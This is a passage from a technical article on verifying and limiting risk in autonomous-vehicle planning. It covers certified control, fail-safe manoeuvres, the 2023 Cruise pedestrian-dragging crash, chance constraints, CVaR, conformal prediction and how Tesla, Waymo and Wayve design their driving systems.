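However, those modules rely on the car's perception software to detect what is on the road, and that software is much larger and usually uses neural networks. Jackson and colleagues argue that a checker should be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it catches dangers across a wide range of conditions), and that a conventional checker cannot be all three. Their example is a checker that reads lidar points directly. In snow, many of those points come from snowflakes.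 If the checker brakes only when at least 10% of the points are close, it can miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than that, and a 90% threshold would miss far more. A threshold low enough to catch the motorcycle would make the car brake for snow. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would solve the problem, but would probably be too complicated to verify.

In certified control, the planner must instead send the checker a certificate with each proposed action, containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. To drive straight on, it might select lidar points spread densely across the path ahead. Each point is evidence that the beam travelled that far without hitting anything, so enough of them rule out any obstacle above a certain size. The planner can use complicated software to choose points that avoid the snowflakes, but the checker only has to confirm that the points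 are dense enough and far enough away. The sensor signs its readings, so the planner cannot fabricate them. If the certificate fails, the checker blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

Jackson and colleagues built a lidar version on a small racing car and formally verified the checker. The car's safety no longer depends on the perception software or the planner being correct, but it still depends on the sensors, brakes and steering working. The lidar certificate also covers only what is in the path now. During a left turn, it could show that the crosswalk is empty, but not that the person on the pavement will stay there. To show that, the checker would need to predict how people move, using assumptions like those behind the occupancy sets.

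### Where the guarantees stop

Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. If the software misses a pedestrian, it computes no occupancy set for them, so a path straight through that person passes the check.

Hidden areas are easier to deal with, because the car can know where it cannot see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the safety check to these areas. The software can assume that a road user may be just out of sight, and allow only speeds from which the car could still stop. If the car can see 40 metres ahead, takes 0.3 seconds to react and has a fail-safe path that brakes at 4 m/s², which the paper chose as a compromise, it may drive at 60 km/h. If the braking is limited to 2 m/s² for the passengers' sake, the maximum speed falls to 43 km/h. A gentler fail-safe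 path therefore slows the car even on the many trips when it never uses that path.

Other road users also break the assumed rules. Pek and Althoff set a pedestrian's maximum acceleration at 0.6 m/s² and maximum speed at 2 m/s. Under these limits, someone walking at 1.4 m/s could cover at most 3.7 metres in two seconds, but a child who breaks into a run at 4 m/s covers 8. The software can widen its prediction once it detects the child running, but the car may already have passed the last point at which it could stop. Wider limits would cover the child but would also make the car stop for many pedestrians who never leave the pavement.

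The rules may also leave out people whom the backup endangers. When the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff's planner ignores the vehicles behind it because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. An emergency stop can therefore pass the check and still cause a rear-end collision. Zheng and colleagues raise the same concern about fail-safe manoeuvres when other drivers break traffic rules.

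Pek, Zahn and Althoff, in *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles*, consider a car caught between a braking vehicle and an accelerating one, as at the end of a motorway queue. Suppose the front vehicle has slowed to 5 m/s and the one behind is travelling at 25 m/s. If the autonomous car slows to 5 m/s to keep its distance, the driver behind hits it with a speed difference of 20 m/s and is legally at fault. If it drives at the average, 15 m/s, the difference from each vehicle is only 10 m/s, but it may also hit the car in front. A controller designed only to avoid blame would slow to 5 m/s, but Pek, Zahn and Althoff recommend allowing the car to drive at 15 m/s and want lawmakers to adapt the traffic rules accordingly.

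### Manoeuvres meant to reduce risk

A minimal risk manoeuvre takes the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop. Zheng and colleagues define a valid manoeuvre as one in which the car stays safe throughout, reaches that condition within a finite time, and remains there. Stopping in lane is quick but may leave the car in moving traffic. Pulling over gets it out of traffic but requires it to drive further, perhaps with damaged sensors.

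Some researchers want these manoeuvres to include hard steering. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction, varying the car's speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road. Steering strategies avoided 81% of the collisions and cut the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. The method assumes that the car's perception system recognises every hazard, so these figures describe how well the car can carry out a manoeuvre once it has understood the situation.

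### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made a minimal risk manoeuvre without having correctly assessed the situation. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024) based his analysis of the crash on their combined report, which became public in January 2024 with redactions in the technical part.

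A car with a human driver hit a woman in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi, about one car length ahead, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, which summarises Exponent's findings, reports that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car until then. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the robotaxi's sensors detected the first collision and that it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

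The taxi then stopped, but its software classified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to respond by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The woman was trapped under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was severely injured but survived. According to Fox Business, Exponent identified three errors behind the decision. The software failed to detect where the woman was, and it was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and about the car's own position.

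Pulling over after a side collision can be sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, but it is dangerous if the car has misjudged the collision. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying put carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious injury from a rear-end crash, while pulling over carries a 1 in 10,000 chance if nobody is under the car and is certain to cause a serious injury if someone is. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is under the car is below about 1 in 1,100. The taxi had been tracking a nearby pedestrian just before the impact and had then lost track of her, so on the information it had, the chance that someone was under it was far higher than that.

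The methods described above would not automatically have prevented this. A checker that used only the obstacles the software currently detected would have found the pullover path clear. To stop the car, it would have had to keep predicting where the woman might be after losing track of her, and to allow for a person thrown by a car, who moves much faster than 2 m/s. Certified control could have blocked the manoeuvre if its designers had required evidence that the space under the car was clear, since the planner would probably have had no sensor readings from there. Either safeguard requires engineers to have anticipated a person under the car.

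Cruise's account to regulators made matters worse. Fortune (2024) reports that in some early communications Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. In meetings with officials, its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that transmission problems stopped some officials from seeing the pullover, and that Cruise's staff did not point it out. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise had tried to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

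California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

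### Planning for more than one future

Since the crash, researchers have applied these checks to new kinds of planner. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, uses reachable sets and fail-safe solutions to safeguard a language model that chooses the car's manoeuvres. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 review covers a broader change, from reacting to detected hazards to preparing for several possible hazards in advance.

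The first approach, which the review calls reactive, includes safety filters and fail-safe stops. Engineers use it mainly for faults inside the car, such as a failed sensor. It needs little computing power on the road, but it can't help if the car detects the problem after a collision is unavoidable. Engineers increasingly use the second approach, which the review calls proactive, to handle uncertainty about other road users.

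A proactive planner works with a tree of possible futures. In the left turn, the tree might have one branch where the oncoming driver slows to let the car in and another where the driver speeds up to catch the light. The planner computes a full path for each branch, finishing the turn in the first and stopping before the oncoming lane in the second. The two paths must be identical until the car can tell whether the driver is slowing or speeding up, so the car might creep forward for a second at a speed that suits both outcomes. If the planner used only the first branch, the car might set off faster and then have to brake hard if the driver sped up.

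The guarantee covers only the futures in the tree, up to the end of the plan. Engineers can extend it beyond the plan by requiring every branch to end in a state from which a reactive filter can keep the car safe. The tree can't include every future, because the number of branches grows too quickly. If each of four road users can do three things, the tree has 81 branches, and if each can choose again a second later, it has 6,561. Planners must therefore discard branches, and may discard the one that actually happens.

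Zheng and colleagues also find that methods for physical hazards, such as a car cutting in, often come with formal guarantees, which depend on assumptions such as bounded errors. Methods for things the car fails to recognise or has never met before rely mostly on tests. The Cruise crash involved both kinds of hazard, because the software had a rule for side collisions and applied it to a different kind of collision.

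Planners can also attach a probability to each branch. In the basic form that the review describes, these probabilities affect only which plan is quickest or most comfortable on average. Every branch must still be free of collisions, so very unlikely behaviour by one driver can keep the car waiting, as in the lane-change proof. The planner can ignore that branch only by leaving it out of the tree, and then the guarantee no longer covers it.

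## Choosing actions under an explicit risk limit

Instead of requiring every branch of its tree to be free of collisions, a planner can attach a probability to each branch and limit the total probability of a collision:

minimise the expected cost of the plan, subject to P(collision) ≤ Δ

The planner minimises a cost function, which usually covers delay and discomfort, subject to a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a bad event to stay below a chosen limit Δ. This comes closest to what the Pennsylvania researchers asked for, since one calculation both bounds the risk and picks the best plan within that bound. However, such a planner takes the first gap that meets the limit, so engineers who also want lower risk wherever it adds little delay or discomfort have to include risk in the cost function.

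### How long a gap is long enough

In the left turn, the car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. Instead of separate errors in distance and speed, assume one error in the estimated time until the oncoming car arrives. It follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. If nobody brakes and any true gap under 4 seconds ends in a collision, the risk is:

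P(collision) = Φ((4 − measured gap) ÷ 0.8)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The measured gap of 5 seconds in the original example gives a risk of 11%, and a gap of 6 seconds gives Φ(−2.5), or 0.6%. A limit of one in a million requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations, or a gap of about 7.8 seconds. The controller can therefore apply the chance constraint by checking whether each measured gap is at least that long.

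Tightening the risk limit from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only 1.3 seconds more here, because very large errors are extremely rare in a Gaussian distribution. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a similar shape near the middle but much heavier tails. The table shows what happens if the errors actually follow this distribution, with the same scale of 0.8 seconds, while the controller assumes a Gaussian.

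| Chosen limit | Gap the controller requires | True risk at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.9 s | 3.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5 s | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.0 s | 0.7% |
| 1 in a million | 7.8 s | 0.25% |

Making the limit 10,000 times stricter reduces the true risk by a factor of only 13. In the last row, the true risk is about 2,500 times the limit. This is partly because this Student-t distribution also has a larger standard deviation, but even with equal standard deviations the true risk would be about 0.08%. A controller that used the true distribution would wait for a gap of about 24 seconds, which it might never find in busy traffic.

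### Sharing the limit among steps

A plan usually has several moments when something can go wrong, and Δ has to cover all of them. The union bound lets the planner give each step its own smaller limit:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

If every step meets its limit, the whole plan meets Δ. The choice of the separate limits is called risk allocation.

After crossing the oncoming lane, the turning car has to cross the crosswalk, where someone is standing on the pavement beside it. If the two steps share the risk limit of one in a million equally, the gap in the oncoming traffic has to be at least 7.9 seconds. But if the person is well back from the kerb, the risk at the crosswalk may be only one in 100 million. The planner can then transfer most of the crosswalk's share to the oncoming lane, which brings the required gap back to 7.8 seconds.

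A planner can repeat this automatically. It solves the problem with equal shares, moves any unused share to the steps that need more, and solves the problem again. The shares never add up to more than Δ, so the bound holds after every round. In this example, reallocation saves a tenth of a second with Gaussian errors and 3 seconds, from 27 to 24, with the Student-t distribution.

### Planning for what the car will find out

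In the calculations so far, the car chooses one action using only what it knows now. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, also accounts for what the car may learn later. Actions lead to new states with known probabilities, and the car observes those states imperfectly. The solution is a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the oncoming driver has a 10% chance of speeding up, and that turning in front of a driver who does so has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. Turning at once then has a risk of 10⁻⁴. The car could instead creep forward for a second and watch, which is assumed to be safe. If the driver speeds up, the software detects it 99% of the time. If the driver holds a steady speed, it reports acceleration by mistake 5% of the time. The policy "turn if the driver seems steady, otherwise wait"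 has this risk:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶

The car still turns in 86% of cases. Under a risk limit of one in a million, a planner that had to choose immediately between turning and waiting would always wait.

*Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019) proposes building a whole vehicle around this kind of planning. The perception software would report how uncertain it is, and messages from other vehicles up to about 300 metres away would cover areas the sensors cannot see. The software would use recorded driving to learn a "probabilistic flow tube", or band of likely paths, for each manoeuvre. Two vehicles risk colliding where their tubes overlap at the same moment. If the car cannot reach the passenger's goal within the risk limit, the planner would identify the source of the risk and suggest changing the goal, for example by allowing more time.

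For the planning step, Khonji and colleagues describe RAO*, then the leading solver for POMDPs with a chance constraint. It starts from the car's current belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and builds a tree of actions and observations, exploring promising branches first and discarding those that would break the risk limit. RAO* does not always find the best policy and does not bound how far its answer is from the best. They cite a newer algorithm of their own that does. They also note that researchers had applied RAO* to driving only in restricted settings, such as when the probabilities of other drivers' actions are known.

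Like the trees of possible futures described earlier, this one grows quickly, so Khonji and colleagues also use longer actions, such as "pass the vehicle in front", which cover the same period in fewer steps. Their paper proposes how the parts could fit together but reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that the resulting limit would hold on a road.

### Counting how bad the crash would be

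A chance constraint on collisions treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, distinguish methods that plan for the worst case, those that plan for the average, and risk-averse methods in between. One risk-averse measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction β of outcomes.

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, explain how it relates to a chance constraint. The value at risk is the cost that only a fraction β of outcomes exceed. If X is a cost that is positive whenever something goes wrong, requiring the value at risk to be at most zero is the same as limiting the probability of trouble to β. CVaR averages the costs beyond that point:

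CVaR(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, X − z)] ÷ β }

E is the expected value, and the best z is the value at risk. The average of the tail is never lower than the point where the tail starts, so a plan whose CVaR is at most zero also meets the chance constraint. In the left turn, X can be 4 seconds minus the true gap. With β at one in a million, the CVaR condition requires a gap of 8.0 seconds under the Gaussian distribution and 29 seconds under the Student-t, compared with 7.8 and 24 seconds under the chance constraint.

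CVaR can also rank actions differently from probability. Compare two ways of making the turn, with invented figures and impact speed as the cost:

| | Creep across | Turn briskly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Impact speed if it happens | 3 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Average over all turns | 0.003 m/s | 0.0012 m/s |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 10,000 | 3 m/s | 12 m/s |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 100 | 0.3 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

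The brisk turn has a lower probability of collision and a lower average cost, but creeping has the lower CVaR if β is below 1 in 2,500. Whoever chooses β therefore influences which manoeuvre the car makes. If every collision were equally severe, CVaR would rank the two turns by collision probability alone, as long as β was larger than both probabilities.

CVaR also gives some protection against a wrong model. Akella and colleagues explain that measures of this type equal the worst average over a set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes each outcome at most 1 ÷ β times as likely as the model does. But an outcome with zero probability in the model has zero probability throughout the set. If the model leaves out the motorcycle hidden behind the oncoming car, CVaR leaves it out too, whatever the value of β.

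### Computing a policy from a Markov model

If the controller can observe the state directly, the model is a Markov decision process, and software can compute the best policy in advance. Qi and colleagues, whose discounted costs for breaking traffic rules were described earlier, combine a model of the car, a model of the traffic and small automata that record which rules the car has broken. They then solve a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Its variables represent how often the car is expected to visit each state, with later visits counting for less.

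Adding a limit on average risk to such a program can make it choose between actions at random. Suppose the limit is one in a million per turn, and the car may take an 8-second gap, with a risk of about 3 in 10 million, or a 6-second gap, with a risk of 0.6%. Always waiting for an 8-second gap uses less than a third of the limit, so a program that minimises waiting time will choose a 6-second gap at random, about once in 8,700 turns. The average risk meets the limit, but the passengers in that one turn face a risk 6,000 times the limit. Engineers can prevent this by forbidding random choices or by limiting the risk of every gap as well as the average.

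PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can compute properties of such a model, including the lowest achievable probability of an accident, and produce the policy that achieves it. A list of hazards must first be turned into states and probabilities, and *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) provides a framework for doing so. In this framework, each risk factor divides the machine's states into safe, risky and unlabelled ones, and events either endanger the machine or reduce the danger.

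Gleirscher's software tool, YAP (Gleirscher, 2020), automates part of the work. Engineers describe each hazard, how sensors detect it and which responses are available, and they score the responses for disruption and nuisance. YAP adds these descriptions to a model of the process and passes the result to PRISM, which can then search for the most productive policy that keeps accumulated risk below a limit.

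The example is a factory cell where a robot arm and a worker share a workbench next to a welding machine, so it is not driving. In the model, the worker enters the cell in 20% of the cases when this is not allowed, and the range sensor misses 5% of entries. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, developed the method further and compared controllers for the cell:

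| Controller | Productivity | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 291 |
| Stops for every hazard | 37.1 | 0 |
| Limits force at the bench, stops if someone enters the cell | 44.8 | 9 |
| Limits force at the bench, slows if someone enters the cell | 51.4 | 68 |

In a refined model, the controller raised the average probability of avoiding an accident from 87% to 97%. For the most dangerous starting state, the probability was 63% with or without the controller. Gleirscher and colleagues say they relied more on the relative risk of activities than on accurate numbers, so these percentages are useful for comparing designs but are not measured accident rates.

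The controller also passed all 100 tests in a detailed simulation of the cell. When the researchers added a second worker, it did not react as that person approached the active welder, because the model included only one worker. Access restrictions during the pandemic prevented tests in the physical cell.

The largest of these models had about 22,000 states, and PRISM took less than a minute per query. A work cell has only a few places where a person can stand. The grid described earlier, with five road users on 200 metres of road, has about 2 × 10²¹ states, so a policy for a busy junction would need a much coarser model than this grid.

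### Putting perception errors into the model

A Markov decision process assumes that the controller knows the state, but a car has only its perception software's estimate of it. DeepDECS, which Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) present in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, adds the measured error of a neural network to the model. The researchers run the network on test data and count how often it reports each class for each true class. They also apply automatic checks that mark some outputs as more trustworthy, and count those cases separately:

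P(report k′ with check result v | true class k) = number of such cases ÷ all test cases of class k

These fractions become transition probabilities in the model. The software then searches for controllers that meet the requirements and choose actions using only the reported class and the check result. The true class stays in the model so that the software can calculate the real risk.

Suppose that someone steps into the crosswalk in 1 in 200 left turns, the network misses 2% of those people, and one miss in ten ends in a collision. The risk is then 10⁻⁵ per turn. The car can reduce this risk by waiting whenever a check finds the network's output untrustworthy. If the network misses only 0.1% of those people while its output passes the check, the risk falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per turn. However, the car will sometimes wait at empty crosswalks.

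Calinescu and colleagues tested two applications in simulation, and neither chooses driving manoeuvres:

- A mobile robot had to decide at each waypoint whether to go on or wait for another moving robot to pass. The requirement was a probability of at least 75% of finishing without a collision. Over 100 journeys at each length, the measured results came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys grew from 100 to 10,000 waypoints.
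- An alert system for a partly automated car had to keep the driver attentive during a 45-minute trip, with limits on both risk and nuisance. The data came from people in a driving simulator. With no checks, the available trade-offs were about 300 units from those possible with perfect perception, on a standard measure of distance. With two checks, the distance fell to 41.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and Mangal, 2024), a later version of the work, also evaluates the method in simulation. The guarantee requires test data that represent what the system will meet in use. The model also assumes that each new report depends only on the true class at that moment. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians, the chance that it misses the same person twice in a row is 0.04% under the model. But if the network has just missed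 a person in dark clothing, it is likely to miss them again, so the real figure could be close to 2%.

### Who carries the risk

The same limit on total risk can be met by dividing the risk among road users in different ways. A car passing between a lorry and a cyclist raises the risk to its own passengers if it moves towards the lorry, and the risk to the cyclist if it moves the other way. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that takes this division of risk into account.

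The planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is again probability times harm, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. The harm formula was fitted to United States crash data and does not include age or sex.

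The planner first looks for paths whose risk is below a maximum acceptable level. Among those, it picks the one with the lowest cost, which combines travel time, comfort and four principles for distributing risk:

- Keep the average risk of all road users low.
- Keep the differences between their risks small.
- Keep the greatest possible harm to anyone low, however unlikely it is.
- Give somewhat less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

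Suppose one path gives the car's passengers a risk of 1 in a million and a cyclist 6 in a million, while another gives each of them 4 in a million. The first path has the lower average risk, at 3.5 in a million. But if the average has a weight of 0.53, the difference has a weight of 0.12, and the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, the weighted sum is 2.5 for the first path and 2.1 for the second. The car therefore takes the second path and accepts more risk for its own passengers.

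Those weights come from Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that derived them from an online survey. The 247 participants were mostly young men, and many were from Germany. Geisslinger ran the planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios and added up the harm from all crashes:

| Planner | Autonomous car | Other road users | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
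|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal risk only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| No risk in the cost | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists and slightly increased the harm to the car. But the planner that minimised only average risk protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well and caused less total harm. The ethical principles behind the combination therefore support it more strongly than these results do. Geisslinger and colleagues had used equal weights in the earlier paper and warned that there were few accidents to compare.

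Some of the scenarios are deliberately dangerous, and the other road users follow fixed paths and never react. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore left the responsibility principle out of the tests. The planner also drew criticism on ethical grounds, and Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) published a reply, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, in the same journal. One objection in the debate was that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can conflict.

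Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues report that objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) and add another. Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the autonomous car's point of view, but a cyclist who cannot tell what the car is about to do faces a different risk from the one the car calculates. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore also model how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move. In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that balanced both views lowered the risk scores of other road users by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own by 7% to 9%, compared with a planner that considered only the car's view. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could predict it are still at an early stage.

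### Every new plan renews the limit

Geisslinger's planner, like most, computes a new path at every time step and applies the same limit each time. The risks add up, as in the hourly total worked out earlier, so a whole manoeuvre can exceed the limit even when every decision stays within it.

Engineers can instead set the limit for the whole manoeuvre and track the risk already taken. In the example of creeping forward, the driver who seems steady still has a 0.12% chance of speeding up, so turning now carries a risk of 1.17 in a million. If a limit of one in a million were applied afresh at this point, the car could not make the turn that the original policy allowed. With a limit on the whole manoeuvre, it could still turn, because it uses none of the permitted risk in the 14% of cases when it waits.

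A car that keeps an account of its risk can also use up its limit. Once it has used nine-tenths, the next gap must be at least 8.2 seconds with Gaussian errors, or about 35 seconds with the Student-t distribution. If the car has already moved into the junction, it may have no path left within the limit.

When no path meets the limit, Geisslinger's planner chooses the one with the lowest risk cost, so the maximum acceptable risk is a target that the planner can exceed. In the thesis, a version without the ethical cost terms exceeded its limit of 10⁻⁵ in about 3% of planning steps. Tightening the limit from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ did not lower the average risk, which went from 7.13 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.25 × 10⁻⁵. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down can cause crashes when other vehicles never react, which would be less of a problem on real roads. A fail-safe path, checked before the car enters the junction,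 would at least ensure a way out as long as other drivers kept to the assumed rules.

The length of the plan also affects how well the car can assess risk. In one of Geisslinger's scenarios, a car with a risk limit of 10⁻⁷ stayed behind a slow scooter because of oncoming lorries. Further experiments showed that planning only 1 second ahead instead of 2 did not allow the risk of overtaking to be assessed properly, so the car might start a manoeuvre that would become dangerous after the end of the plan.

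### Errors in the tails

Enforcing a risk limit of one in a million requires an accurate estimate of the probability of very large errors, and ordinary test data contain few such errors. In the left turn, the Gaussian and Student-t distributions differ most for errors of more than 3.8 seconds. If the Student-t is correct, such an error occurs about once in 400 gaps. An engineer with 200 recorded gaps would have a 60% chance of seeing none and might reasonably accept the Gaussian. Confirming a rate of one in a million directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million gaps without a failure.

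Engineers can reduce the problem by combining statistics with physics. A car 7.8 seconds away at 14 m/s is about 109 metres away. Even with the sensor errors assumed earlier, it would have to accelerate at nearly 6 m/s² for 4 seconds to arrive in time to hit the turning car. Few drivers accelerate that hard, and many cars cannot. A worst-case prediction therefore rules out most of the Student-t tail. The remaining risk comes mainly from gross perception mistakes, such as a missed motorcycle or a speed assigned to the wrong vehicle, which engineers can study separately.

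A planner with poor tail estimates can still be useful for minimising risk. If it underestimates the risk of every option by the same factor, it ranks them correctly and chooses the safest one, but the actual risk can exceed the stated limit by up to that factor. The ranking can be wrong if the errors differ between options, for example if the planner is accurate about cars and overconfident about pedestrians.

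### Margins from recorded errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from past errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Engineers record n past errors, such as how many seconds sooner each oncoming car arrived than the software predicted, and sort them from smallest to largest. For a chosen failure rate α, the margin is the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The chance that the next error exceeds this margin is then at most α.

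With 999 recorded gaps and α at 1 in 1,000, the margin is the largest error in the list. If the errors follow the Student-t distribution, this error is typically about 5 seconds, so the car would need a gap of about 9 seconds. The Gaussian formula would accept a gap of 6.5 seconds, with a true risk of 1.4%. But the method needs 999,999 recorded gaps to support a limit of one in a million.

The guarantee is also an average. If a tenth of the turns take place at night, an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean 1 in 2,000 by day and 1 in 180 at night. Engineers can calculate separate margins for day and night, but each needs its own data.

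Most importantly, the data must be exchangeable, meaning that the recorded cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Driving can break this condition, for example when the fleet moves to a new city or winter arrives. Recordings from a single drive also resemble one another, so a thousand of them may contain much less information than a thousand separate drives.

The controller's choices also affect the failure rate, because it turns only when it measures a long gap, and those gaps include the ones it has overestimated. Suppose the margin fails for 1 in 1,000 gaps and the controller accepts 2% of gaps. If every failure is among the accepted gaps, the margin fails for 5% of them.

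Changing the planner can also change the data. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the car merged into a narrow gap when the model assumed that other drivers could predict the car's movements well, and waited for a larger gap when it assumed they could not. Recordings made when the model assumes poor prediction would contain few narrow merges. Other drivers on real roads would also react to the car, unlike those in the simulations.

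Engineers can partly address these problems by calibrating the margin using only gaps that the controller accepted, and by recalibrating after every software update. The car can also widen its margin after each failure and narrow it after a run of successes. Adjusting the margin this way keeps the long-run failure rate near its target even when conditions change, but it gives no guarantee for any particular turn, and the margin widens only after a failure.

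Engineers can also allow for a limited change in conditions. If the probability of every event on the road differs by at most ε from its probability in the recordings, the failure rate is at most α + ε. For a limit of 1 in 100, an ε of 1 in 1,000 makes little difference. For a limit of one in a million, engineers would have to show that going from summer to winter changed the probability of every relevant event by less than one in a million.

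## Learned driving models without a separate decision controller

O'Kelly and colleagues could repair their T-junction controller because they could read the guard that ignored the other car's speed. A learned driving model has no such guard. Its single neural network outputs a path, or only the next steering and pedal command, and whatever it has learned about safe gaps is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers who want it to wait for longer gaps have to retrain it, which may also change how it behaves at crosswalks.

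The decision is therefore visible only in the output. A path that crosses the oncoming lane is a decision to turn left, and one that ends at the line is a decision to wait. The decision is even harder to identify when a model returns only the next command, because the start of a turn can look the same as creeping forward for a better view.

### Which deployed systems work this way

Tesla has gone furthest in developing driving models without a separate decision controller. Tesla (2025) told shareholders that it uses a camera-only architecture with neural networks trained on data from its fleet. Elluswamy (2025), head of the company's AI team, explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that a single network takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action, without an explicit step that identifies vehicles and road edges. Elluswamy (2026) reported in *Building Foundational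 Models for Robotics at Tesla* that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were carrying passengers without safety monitors.

His main argument is that engineers cannot write human preferences down as rules. If there is a puddle ahead and the oncoming lane is empty, whether to drive round the puddle depends on how far the car can see, what might be coming and how bad the puddle is. A separate rule for each of these factors would not settle the decision.

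The same network can also produce a 3D model of its surroundings or explain a choice in words, which helps engineers find faults. But Elluswamy says that only the control actions matter in the car. A network could describe a pedestrian correctly and still steer too close, so a good explanation is weak evidence of a good decision. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy did not describe a separate layer that checks the network's output, although the cars may have one.

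Waymo rejects this design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that the company trains as a whole but also outputs objects and road features in a form other software can check. A separate layer in the car then verifies each trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws and is itself based on AI, so it differs from the small, formally proven checkers described earlier. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, explained this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate".

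Nvidia's driver-assistance software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA also runs two systems in parallel, an end-to-end model and a classical safety stack, according to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*.

It is less clear whether the British company Wayve uses a separate decision controller. Shirouzu reports that its system turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, much as Tesla's does. However, Wayve advertises a "safety-by-design architecture" in a funding announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that one of Wayve's diagrams includes a "safety expert sub-system" but says it could find no explanation of what the sub-system does. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Mercedes-Benz would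 put the system in production cars within two years.

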